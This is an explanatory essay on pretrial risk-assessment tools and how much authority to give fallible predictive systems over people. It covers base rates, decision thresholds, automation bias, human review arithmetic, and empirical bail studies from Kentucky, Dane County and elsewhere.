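# How much authority to give fallible predictive systems over people

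## Predictions, errors and degrees of authority

Courts, welfare offices, police forces, insurers, hospitals and employers use predictive systems to help decide what happens to individual people. Such a system turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the person is, for example, to miss a court date or have a tumour. These systems make mistakes, and the institutions that use them know it. A human official usually makes the final decision, at least formally.

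In US bail hearings, for example, a judge usually takes only minutes to set the conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a tool named the Public Safety Assessment gives judges a score in more than 40 counties. It adds up points for nine risk factors. A high score may contribute to a judge's decision to keep someone in jail who would have appeared in court, and a low score to a decision to release someone who commits an assault the following week.

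How much weight should the judge give to that total? How much does it influence the judge in practice, even where the court record shows only a human decision? And who is responsible when the result is wrong: the judge, the county that adopted the tool, the people who built it, or nobody? The same three questions come up wherever an institution scores people, and some arithmetic makes them easier to handle.

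### How a score is made, and why it errs

The makers of the Public Safety Assessment ran a regression on about 750,000 past cases. This statistical procedure measured how strongly each recorded fact was linked to later trouble, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Facts with a stronger link got more points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, adds that the makers seem to have rounded the points to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A new defendant's total therefore summarizes how earlier people with similar records turned out.

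Much of what is called artificial intelligence in courts is about this simple. Albright describes COMPAS, a commercial tool with hundreds of inputs, as a black-box machine learning model, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a weighted sum. The vendor publishes little about how it works, so outsiders can't easily tell which description is right. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in real use for predicting crime, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

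A better model would still make errors. Suppose the best possible score gives each of a hundred people a 30% chance of missing court. If the judge detains them all, about 70 people who would have appeared stay in jail, and if the judge releases them all, about 30 fail to appear. The score can't distinguish the 70 from the 30 because it gives them all the same number. More data would split the group a little further, but what people do also depends on things that no file contains and on events that have not happened yet. The files are also flawed, because rearrest records partly reflect where the police were looking and old court data reflect the prejudices of the institutions that produced them.

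A predictive system can flag a person for an event that would not have happened or a condition they do not have (a false positive), or fail to flag a person for whom the event happens or the condition is present (a false negative). The number of each kind of error depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group for whom the predicted thing is true. People tend to judge this effect poorly.

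In a group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 3%, 300 are true cases. A good system might catch 80% of them and correctly clear 90% of everyone else.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,210 people flagged, 240, or about one in five, are true cases. The system is working as expected, but so many people are not cases that the tenth of them it wrongly flags outnumber the true cases it correctly flags. If the base rate were 30%, about 77% of the same system's flags would be right.

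The table also shows why plain accuracy is a bad measure. This system classifies 89.7% of people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly and be useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is more than 95% accurate.

For this reason researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial tools and found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The imaginary system in the table, with its 80% and 90%, would normally have an AUC of 0.85 or more, so the example assumes a more accurate tool than those in the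 review.

Still, a flag raises the estimate for a person almost sevenfold, from 3% to 20%, and the lack of one lowers it to about 0.7%. Whether 20% is enough to act on depends on the action.

### Where to draw the line

An institution has to turn a probability into a yes or a no, and the score above which it acts is the threshold. There is a standard rule for where to put it. Call the probability of the event *p*. If the institution acts, it makes a mistake only when the event would not have happened, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the event does happen, and the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, which works out as:

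*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the institution should act when the predicted probability of the event is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

Of the 1,210 flags, 970 are wrong and 240 are right, a ratio of about four to one. Acting on all of them is therefore worth it only if missing a true case is more than about four times as bad as acting against one person wrongly. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether to act. Someone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad will want to act on all the flags, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad will want to leave all 1,210 people alone.

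Data can't settle where to set the threshold. Researchers can measure how many days people spend in jail after being wrongly flagged and how many lose their jobs, but not how many lost jobs preventing one assault is worth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical, and ask whether violent crimes should have a lower one. The choice is harder because a false positive harms the defendant, while a false negative harms a victim and perhaps the career of the official who let the defendant go.

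The rule also makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that intervening prevents the harm. If a home visit or a night in jail doesn't, the institution pays for the intervention and the harm still happens, so the threshold should be higher. The second is that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people who score 10% go on to do what was predicted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies publish calibration figures. An institution that sets its threshold at 10% on an uncalibrated score doesn't know how many needless interventions it is accepting to prevent each harm.

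### Why anyone gave formulas authority in the first place

The main reason to use a formula in these decisions, despite four wrong flags for every right one, is that people without formulas seldom forecast better and often forecast worse.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information, perhaps talks to colleagues, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation turns the same information into a forecast. Meehl concluded that the studies of his day strongly favoured statistical prediction, according to Grove's *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work. Psychologists did not much like this conclusion and spent decades testing it.

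The finding held up in later reviews. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method almost always as good as the clinical one or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage at about 10% in accuracy. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so its advantage is real but smaller than the finding's reputation suggests. Part of that advantage is probably consistency, since an equation always gives the same answer to the same facts and a tired judge may not.

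Meehl's result justifies less authority over people than it seems to. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a modern justification of the result and explains that it requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Predicting whether a man will appear in court on the 14th meets these conditions well enough, but deciding what would be best for a child does not.

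In their 2024 law review essay *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi object to how people use findings like Meehl's. They describe an "Awful Human Argument" (people decide badly, so let machines do it) and a "Better Together Argument" (machines give people more information, and more information is better). In their view, both neglect the moral and emotional side of deciding about a human being. The parts of a case that fit in a database also tend to crowd out the parts that don't. This objection doesn't answer Meehl, because he was comparing forecasts, and a forecast of who will miss court contains no moral judgement to leave out. It has a good deal of force against the step from forecast to decision, because that step depends on C_FP and C_FN, which can't be derived from the 750,000 past cases.

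Meehl tested formulas against experts, whereas institutions such as courts give experts the formula to use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on distinguishing three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and what happens to decisions when a person has the tool. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a tool can beat judges in a simulation and then change nothing in court because the judges ignore it.

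### Degrees of authority

Institutions can hand over more or less of a decision to a predictive system. Albright describes a spectrum of four settings: no algorithmic information, predictions, recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. Two more belong in between, because much actual practice falls there.

1. No score. The official decides from the file and whatever the person says.
2. Score only. The judge reads "moderate risk" and makes of it what they like.
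3. Recommendation. The judge reads "release without money bail".
4. Default. The recommended action goes ahead unless the official departs from it and gives a reason.
5. Trigger for a further step. A score above the threshold starts something without anyone choosing to start it, such as an investigation or a second look at a scan. A person decides what happens after that.
6. Automatic decision. The score settles the matter, and no one looks at the case before the result takes effect.

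The move from a score to a recommendation looks like a matter of wording and is much more than that. A recommendation proposes an action, so somebody has already picked a threshold, and with it a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. As Albright notes, many different recommendations are compatible with the same prediction. The official who receives "release" gets a forecast and a value judgement in one word, and can't see where one stops and the other begins. (It also changes behaviour: Albright found that Kentucky judges set more lenient bail once a recommendation accompanied a score they already had.)

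A trigger is harder to rank than the other degrees of authority because the official keeps the final decision, but the step it sets off is automatic and some steps do harm. Having a second doctor read a scan does the patient no harm, but an investigation can cause a family months of worry even if it ends with an apology.

The rules described so far can differ from what happens in practice, and the most useful idea for understanding that difference comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their account, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but checking whether it is any good takes time and effort. A boss who hasn't checked does best to approve it, because choosing something else risks a worse result. The subordinate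 then has real authority without formal authority.

In their model, the boss becomes informed with probability E, which depends on how much effort she puts in. Suppose the boss is a caseworker and the subordinate is a system that always has a recommendation. If the caseworker has time to investigate one case in five fully, E is 20%. In the other 80% of cases, she follows the recommendation because that is sensible given what she knows about them. The system has real authority over those cases, even though she signs the decisions.

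Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Both are common in courts and welfare offices. An institution can therefore hand real authority to software without changing any rules, by giving its staff more cases per day.

The comparison has a limit. A human subordinate has interests of their own, and in the model the boss's loss from rubber-stamping depends on how far those interests differ from hers. Software has no career to advance. The people who chose its target and its threshold do have aims, however, and those might be to save money or to avoid a scandal, which the caseworker may not share. (Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, have since put an AI system into the model itself.)

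### What a human reviewer adds

The usual safeguard against these problems is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. This review reduces errors only if the person corrects more of them than they introduce.

Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors. The reviewer also overturns a share *w* of the outputs that were correct, and so creates new errors. The error rate after review is:

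*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 10%, *c* = 40% and *w* = 5%, the system gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of these but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 105 errors, so review raises the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one.

Being eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one is not enough, because right outputs are nine times as common. In general, review reduces errors only if *c*/*w* is larger than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that errs in 30% of cases, the reviewer needs to be a bit more than twice as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, which most competent people could manage. For a system that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer needs to be more than 49 times as likely, so by this measure more accurate systems are harder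 for a person to improve on.

This reviewer makes 85 overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) in 1,000 cases, and more than half of them are mistakes. An institution that counted only the overrides could not detect these mistakes, and could take the override rate as a sign of healthy independence.

The formula counts every error equally, which is a choice, as the threshold rule showed. If the 40 errors the reviewer corrects are all missed cases, the 45 new ones are all false alarms, and a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, then the reviewer does a great deal of good. People may also want a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as having someone to argue with. But supporting the claim that review makes decisions more accurate requires measuring *c* and *w*.

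### Automation bias

The catch rate *c* depends on how carefully the reviewer checks, and people check less carefully when a machine has already checked. Psychologists first studied this in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, working with pilots in the 1990s, named it automation bias and described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts one of their simulations, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

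The bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a detectable problem because the system gave no warning. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking other information, or even though that information contradicts it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

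Of the six events without a prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided students 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges in front of them were correct, and only one aided student followed none. Overall, however, the aided students did better, with an average of 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

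These averages can be put into the review formula. The aid erred on 12 events in 100, so *e* is 12%. The students corrected about 47% of its errors and erred on about 5.6% of the events the aid got right. The resulting error rate is 11.3%, compared with 12% if the aid had operated the buttons itself. So the aid helped the students quite a lot, but their review prevented less than one additional error per hundred events, which is too small a gain to rely on.

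The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with a joystick to distract them, but the evidence gives little reason to expect professionals at a desk to do better. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, the habit of not monitoring a machine that usually works, affects experts as well as beginners and does not go away with simple practice. Complacency is closely related to automation bias. They tied complacency to doing several tasks at once, but later work cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found automation bias in single tasks too, including reading scans. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and treat automation bias as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration.

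Excessive trust in machines does not fully explain automation bias. Skitka's students thought the aid was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed it anyway. Researchers still disagree about whether the main cause is saved effort or misplaced trust. Jovchevski and colleagues think both occur and that the difference matters for blame. In what they call weak automation bias, the person never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, which looks like negligence. In the strong form, the person has the evidence in view and defers to the machine anyway. They would not count a bad approval as automation bias if the official's workload left no reasonable chance to check. In that case, the obvious place to look for blame is with whoever set the workload.

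People also show the opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After watching an algorithm make a mistake, they often avoid or override it, even when it forecasts better than they do. In the review formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *w*. Either one makes the reviewed decision worse, and a single office can easily have both.

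## Bail judges and pretrial risk scores

Researchers have studied bail more closely than almost any other setting in which an official receives a score about a person. The law gives the judge a narrow task, courts keep records, and it is fairly easy to define the outcomes, which are whether the defendant came back to court and whether the police arrested them again. The results seem to conflict at first. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' decisions a great deal. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a recommendation changed judges' decisions slightly and made them no more accurate. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have done better if they had stopped overriding the tool.

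### A first hearing

After an arrest in Kentucky in 2011, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the person in jail, worked out a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. According to Albright, the judge heard a summary and decided in a few minutes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a city where defendants do appear before the judge, by video from the local jail, but generally for less than five minutes. The prosecutor is almost never there, and the public defender adds little. The judge has usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that includes the score.

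Judges can release a defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or demand money. In some places they can also refuse release. They are legally supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, and people awaiting trial make up about two-thirds of US jail inmates.

The Public Safety Assessment turns its nine risk factors into three scores. The factors are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to jail or prison. The assessment does not use race or gender.

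The scoring rules are public. For the risk of missing court, a pending charge, a past conviction and an old missed court date each add one point, and a recent missed date adds two, or four if there was more than one. A woman with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed date last year gets four of seven possible points, which a table converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A second set of points rates the risk of a new arrest on the same scale, and a third produces a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

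A fixed formula called the Decision-Making Framework then combines the three scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, to produce a recommendation (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). In Dane County, the formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. Because these local considerations differ between counties, the same woman could get a recommendation of a signature bond in one county and cash bail in the next.

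### Selective labels

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and jails the other 40, and 12 of the 60 miss court. An evaluator can say that 12 releases went wrong but can't count the needless detentions, because the jailed defendants had no chance to miss court. If a tool would have released ten of the 40, no record shows whether they would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe.

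Released defendants show how jailed defendants with the same recorded history would have behaved only if whatever else the judge saw doesn't predict behaviour. For example, two men may have identical files, but the judge jails the one with a gang tattoo and releases the one who shows remorse. If the tattoo is a sign of higher risk, the jailed man was riskier than his file suggested, and the released man's good behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed man would have done. The files can't show whether the tattoo matters, because they don't record it.

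Researchers use random assignment to get around this. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behavior of defendants whom only a lenient judge would release then gives some idea of how a strict judge's jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers can also show judges the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and withhold it in the rest.

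Selective labels affect judges as well as researchers. A release that goes wrong may harm someone and make the news, but a needless detention produces no event that would let anyone identify it as a mistake.

### What a recommendation did in Kentucky

Albright avoided the problem of unseen outcomes by studying what judges decided rather than whether they were right. Kentucky suited this approach because its judges already had risk levels when the state added recommendations.

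From March 2011 to June 2013 the state used the same tool throughout, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of yes-or-no questions mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the points. On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, began recommending release without money bail ("lenient bail", in Albright's terms) for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

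The legislature set the cut-off for lenient bail at 14 points, far above the 4 points that would have matched existing practice. About 90% of cases scored below 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%.

In one of two analyses of about 131,000 initial bail decisions, Albright used a difference-in-differences design. She compared the change over time among low- and moderate-risk cases, which the recommendation covered, with the change among high-risk cases, which it didn't. Lenient bail in the covered group rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, from a base of 31%. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so before June 2011, but she had less than three months of data from that period because the state had changed its scoring in March. Under the same law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests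 for many misdemeanours, so she dropped those offences in case this had changed the mix of defendants.

Her other design, a difference-in-discontinuities, looked only at cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are almost equally risky, but the judge received a recommendation only for the defendant with 13. Comparing the two directly would mislead, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, so Albright measured how much the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off changed after June 2011.

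| Gap in lenient bail (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk, where it does not change | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the call, but afterwards they had to include it, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Only the level changes at the line in the bottom row of the table, where the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised lenient bail for marginal cases by roughly 30% to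 40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges must already have known that these people were low risk, yet the group's rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it contains no new forecast. It's less clear how long such changes last. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* cites research on Kentucky and Virginia which found that risk tools did not produce a significant and lasting rise in pretrial release, because judges often overrode them and relied on them less over time.

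### Blame as a reason to follow

Albright proposes that judges who already knew the risk level still responded to a recommendation based on it because the recommendation lowered their liability for a visible mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature.

Her model treats the judge's costs as damage to reputation. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant without money bail misses court or commits a crime, and *M* the cost to the judge when that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

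*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*

This resembles the threshold rule for acting on a score, except that the losses here are the judge's and may differ greatly from those of defendants or victims. Suppose that money bail jails half of those who get it and that a visible mistake is ten times as bad for the judge as a detention. The judge will then set money bail whenever *p* is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a mistake, the cut-off rises to 10%. A defendant with an 8% risk is then released without money bail, even though his estimated risk is the same.

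Under the model, if recommendations worked only by informing judges, the 2011 law should have had no effect, because judges could learn from a "lenient bail" recommendation only that the risk was low or moderate, which they already knew. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should have set lenient bail more often for defendants below the cut-off and as often as before for those above it. The Kentucky data fit the blame explanation.

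Albright's evidence that the recommendation mattered is much better than her evidence of why it mattered. Her findings would also fit explanations other than blame. The recommendation came from the legislature, and a judge might follow it out of respect for the law, or because agreeing is less trouble than giving a reason. Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York, for example, routinely said in court that the law forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

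If judges follow recommendations in order to protect themselves, they should do so most when voters are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have prevented little of it. The incentive that made Kentucky judges more lenient can evidently make other judges harsher when the recommendation is to detain.

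A study of US immigration detention supports the same conclusion. According to Albright, David Hausman found in 2024 that release rates at Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after release recommendations disappeared from its risk assessments. She notes that the agency's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman's figure mixes the effect of losing the recommendation with the effect of a different forecast.

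### The Dane County trial

None of this shows whether judges decide better with a tool. Researchers tested this in a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomized field trial of a risk assessment's effect on judges. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without them in the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

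| Share of cases | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge sets signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommends signature bond, judge sets cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge sets cash bail (total) | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, but the total rate of cash bail hardly changed. They set cash bail somewhat more often when the tool recommended it and somewhat less often when it didn't. The liability explanation predicts both changes, but so does an ordinary response to information, because Dane County's judges received the forecast and the recommendation together. They still rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail.

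To measure accuracy, the researchers counted a decision as a false positive if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and as a false negative if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or got arrested. Nobody can observe the false positives directly, but randomization let the researchers measure how their number changed.

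Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, 700 of whom would behave well on a signature bond. The researchers don't know that number, but they know that random assignment made it about the same in both halves. If 600 well-behaved defendants received signature bonds in one half and only 580 in the other, the second half has 20 more false positives, meaning defendants who got cash bail but would have behaved well on a signature bond. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the number of false positives in either half.

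By this method, the recommendation made no significant difference to overall error, false positives or false negatives, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The estimates were fairly precise. However, judges saw recommendations in half their cases and could have learned from them how to handle the rest, which would hide some of the effect. The researchers assumed that recommendations in one case did not affect decisions in others, and they restricted the analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible. They also used interim data, from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and present the results as an illustration of their method.

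The tool never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the errors it would have made alone. Even so, it clearly produced more false positives than the judge, especially for non-white defendants, and did not significantly reduce false negatives. Its overall error rate was also higher for new violent crime.

Whether this makes the judge the better choice depends on how bad each mistake is. For new violent crime, the data support choosing the judge if you think a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime. If you think the missed crime is ten times as bad as the needless bail, the data are inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and the data did not support choosing the tool at any of them.

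The tool did poorly partly because of how the comparison works. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants based on three different risks, but the comparison counts only new violent crime, which occurred in about 5% of cases. Most of those recommendations therefore had to be false positives, including any for people who were likely only to miss court.

The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open large language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and less accurate overall. They told the model to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", but didn't define that or supply local rates of misconduct. The result is a reason to be cautious about handing bail decisions to a general-purpose chatbot, but it is a weak test of what a language model could do with better instructions, and newer models are far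 more capable.

The best rule the researchers found for using the tool selectively was to show judges its recommendation only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing the recommendation, that rule would reduce the error rate for new crime by only about one percentage point.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues came to a much less favorable view of judges. They studied a city that developed its own risk tool and began giving judges the tool's scores and release recommendations in the mid-2000s. The version they examined, in use from 2016 to early 2020, recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode about 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention recommendations.

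The researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had chosen which defendants to release, at the same release rate as each judge. Judges had jailed some of the defendants the tool would have released, so the researchers estimated those defendants' likely behaviour from that of similar defendants released by more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the tool did better on fairness as well as accuracy, Angelova and colleagues report in the published version of the paper. The study covered only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so about six beat the tool.

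Those six or so judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, and for similar-looking defendants, so they were not simply more cautious or more willing to follow it. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

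The law in this city and the study's results mostly answer the objection that the weaker judges may have been pursuing some other goal, though they can't rule out every private motive. The law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at violent crime alone or at different groups of defendants.

The best-known case for giving a tool more authority is a simulation that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018 as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a machine learning model on New York City bail records and compared its choices with those of real judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have either cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

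The simulation also showed where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people who faced a serious charge as dangerous.

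No court has let this model decide its cases, so these figures show what better predictions could achieve if judges followed them completely. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occur would improve outcomes, but the case for replacing every decision depended on how one weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release.

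### How these results can all hold

The judge in Dane County outperformed the tool, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. The results differ partly because the tools and places were different. Kleinberg's model was more advanced than either tool. Dane County is also only one county, and its judges may resemble the tenth in the mid-Atlantic city who beat the tool.

How each team measured error probably matters just as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool by its actual recommendations, which depend on the threshold the county chose. Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold until the tool released as many people as the judge did, so their comparison measures only whether the judge or the tool is better at identifying risky defendants. A tool can do better than the judge on one comparison and worse on the other. In this imaginary example, 20 of 100 defendants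 would miss court if released.

| | Bail set for | Of whom would miss court | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Tool at the county's threshold | 36 | 13 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Same tool, threshold moved to match the judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The tool makes one more error than the judge at the county's threshold, but four fewer at a threshold that yields the judge's rate of setting bail. The forecasts are the same in both rows, so a county in this position would do better to adjust its framework than to abandon the scores.

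The teams also compared different things. The Dane County trial compared judges who had a recommendation with judges who didn't, while the mid-Atlantic study compared judges who had a tool with the tool alone. Judges who override the tool badly could do worse than the tool alone and still decide no worse than they would have without it.

The Kentucky results fit easily with the other findings because Albright did not measure accuracy. The recommendation there changed decisions substantially because the legislature had set it far from judges' existing practice and in a direction that reduced their exposure to blame. This reconciliation is plausible but untested, since nobody has yet applied all of these measures to the same judges and the same tool.

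### Can people tell a good score from a bad one?

The successful judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently knew when to depart from the tool. In 2019, Green and Chen tested whether ordinary people have that ability. They proposed that people who make decisions with an algorithm's help should predict more accurately than they would alone, be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's and rely on it accordingly, and not respond to it differently depending on race or gender.

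The researchers built a risk assessment from the records of 47,141 felony defendants, using five facts about each, such as age and prior arrests. They could use only defendants who had been released, so selective labels limited the experiment too. They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make predictions with the assessment's help. Some predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of release, and others made predictions about loan applicants. The researchers also varied how they presented the assessment.

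Nearly every version of the experiment made people's predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't effectively judge the quality of the assessment's predictions or their own in any version, and they didn't rely on the assessment more when it performed better. They also showed racial bias in how they responded to it. Green and Chen stress that the participants were not judges, so the experiment can't show what happens in court. But judges have little chance to learn to evaluate these predictions on the job, because they never find out what the people they jail would have done if released.

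In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

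The review also finds little sign that judges rely too much on the tools. Judges override them often, and in Virginia the influence of recommendations declined over time. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that automation bias leads judges to approve whatever the tool recommends. It is less reassuring about the quality of their decisions, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose their overrides badly. The review also omits Albright's Kentucky study, which found a larger effect. The small average effect may mean only that the tools in most places recommended roughly what judges were already doing.

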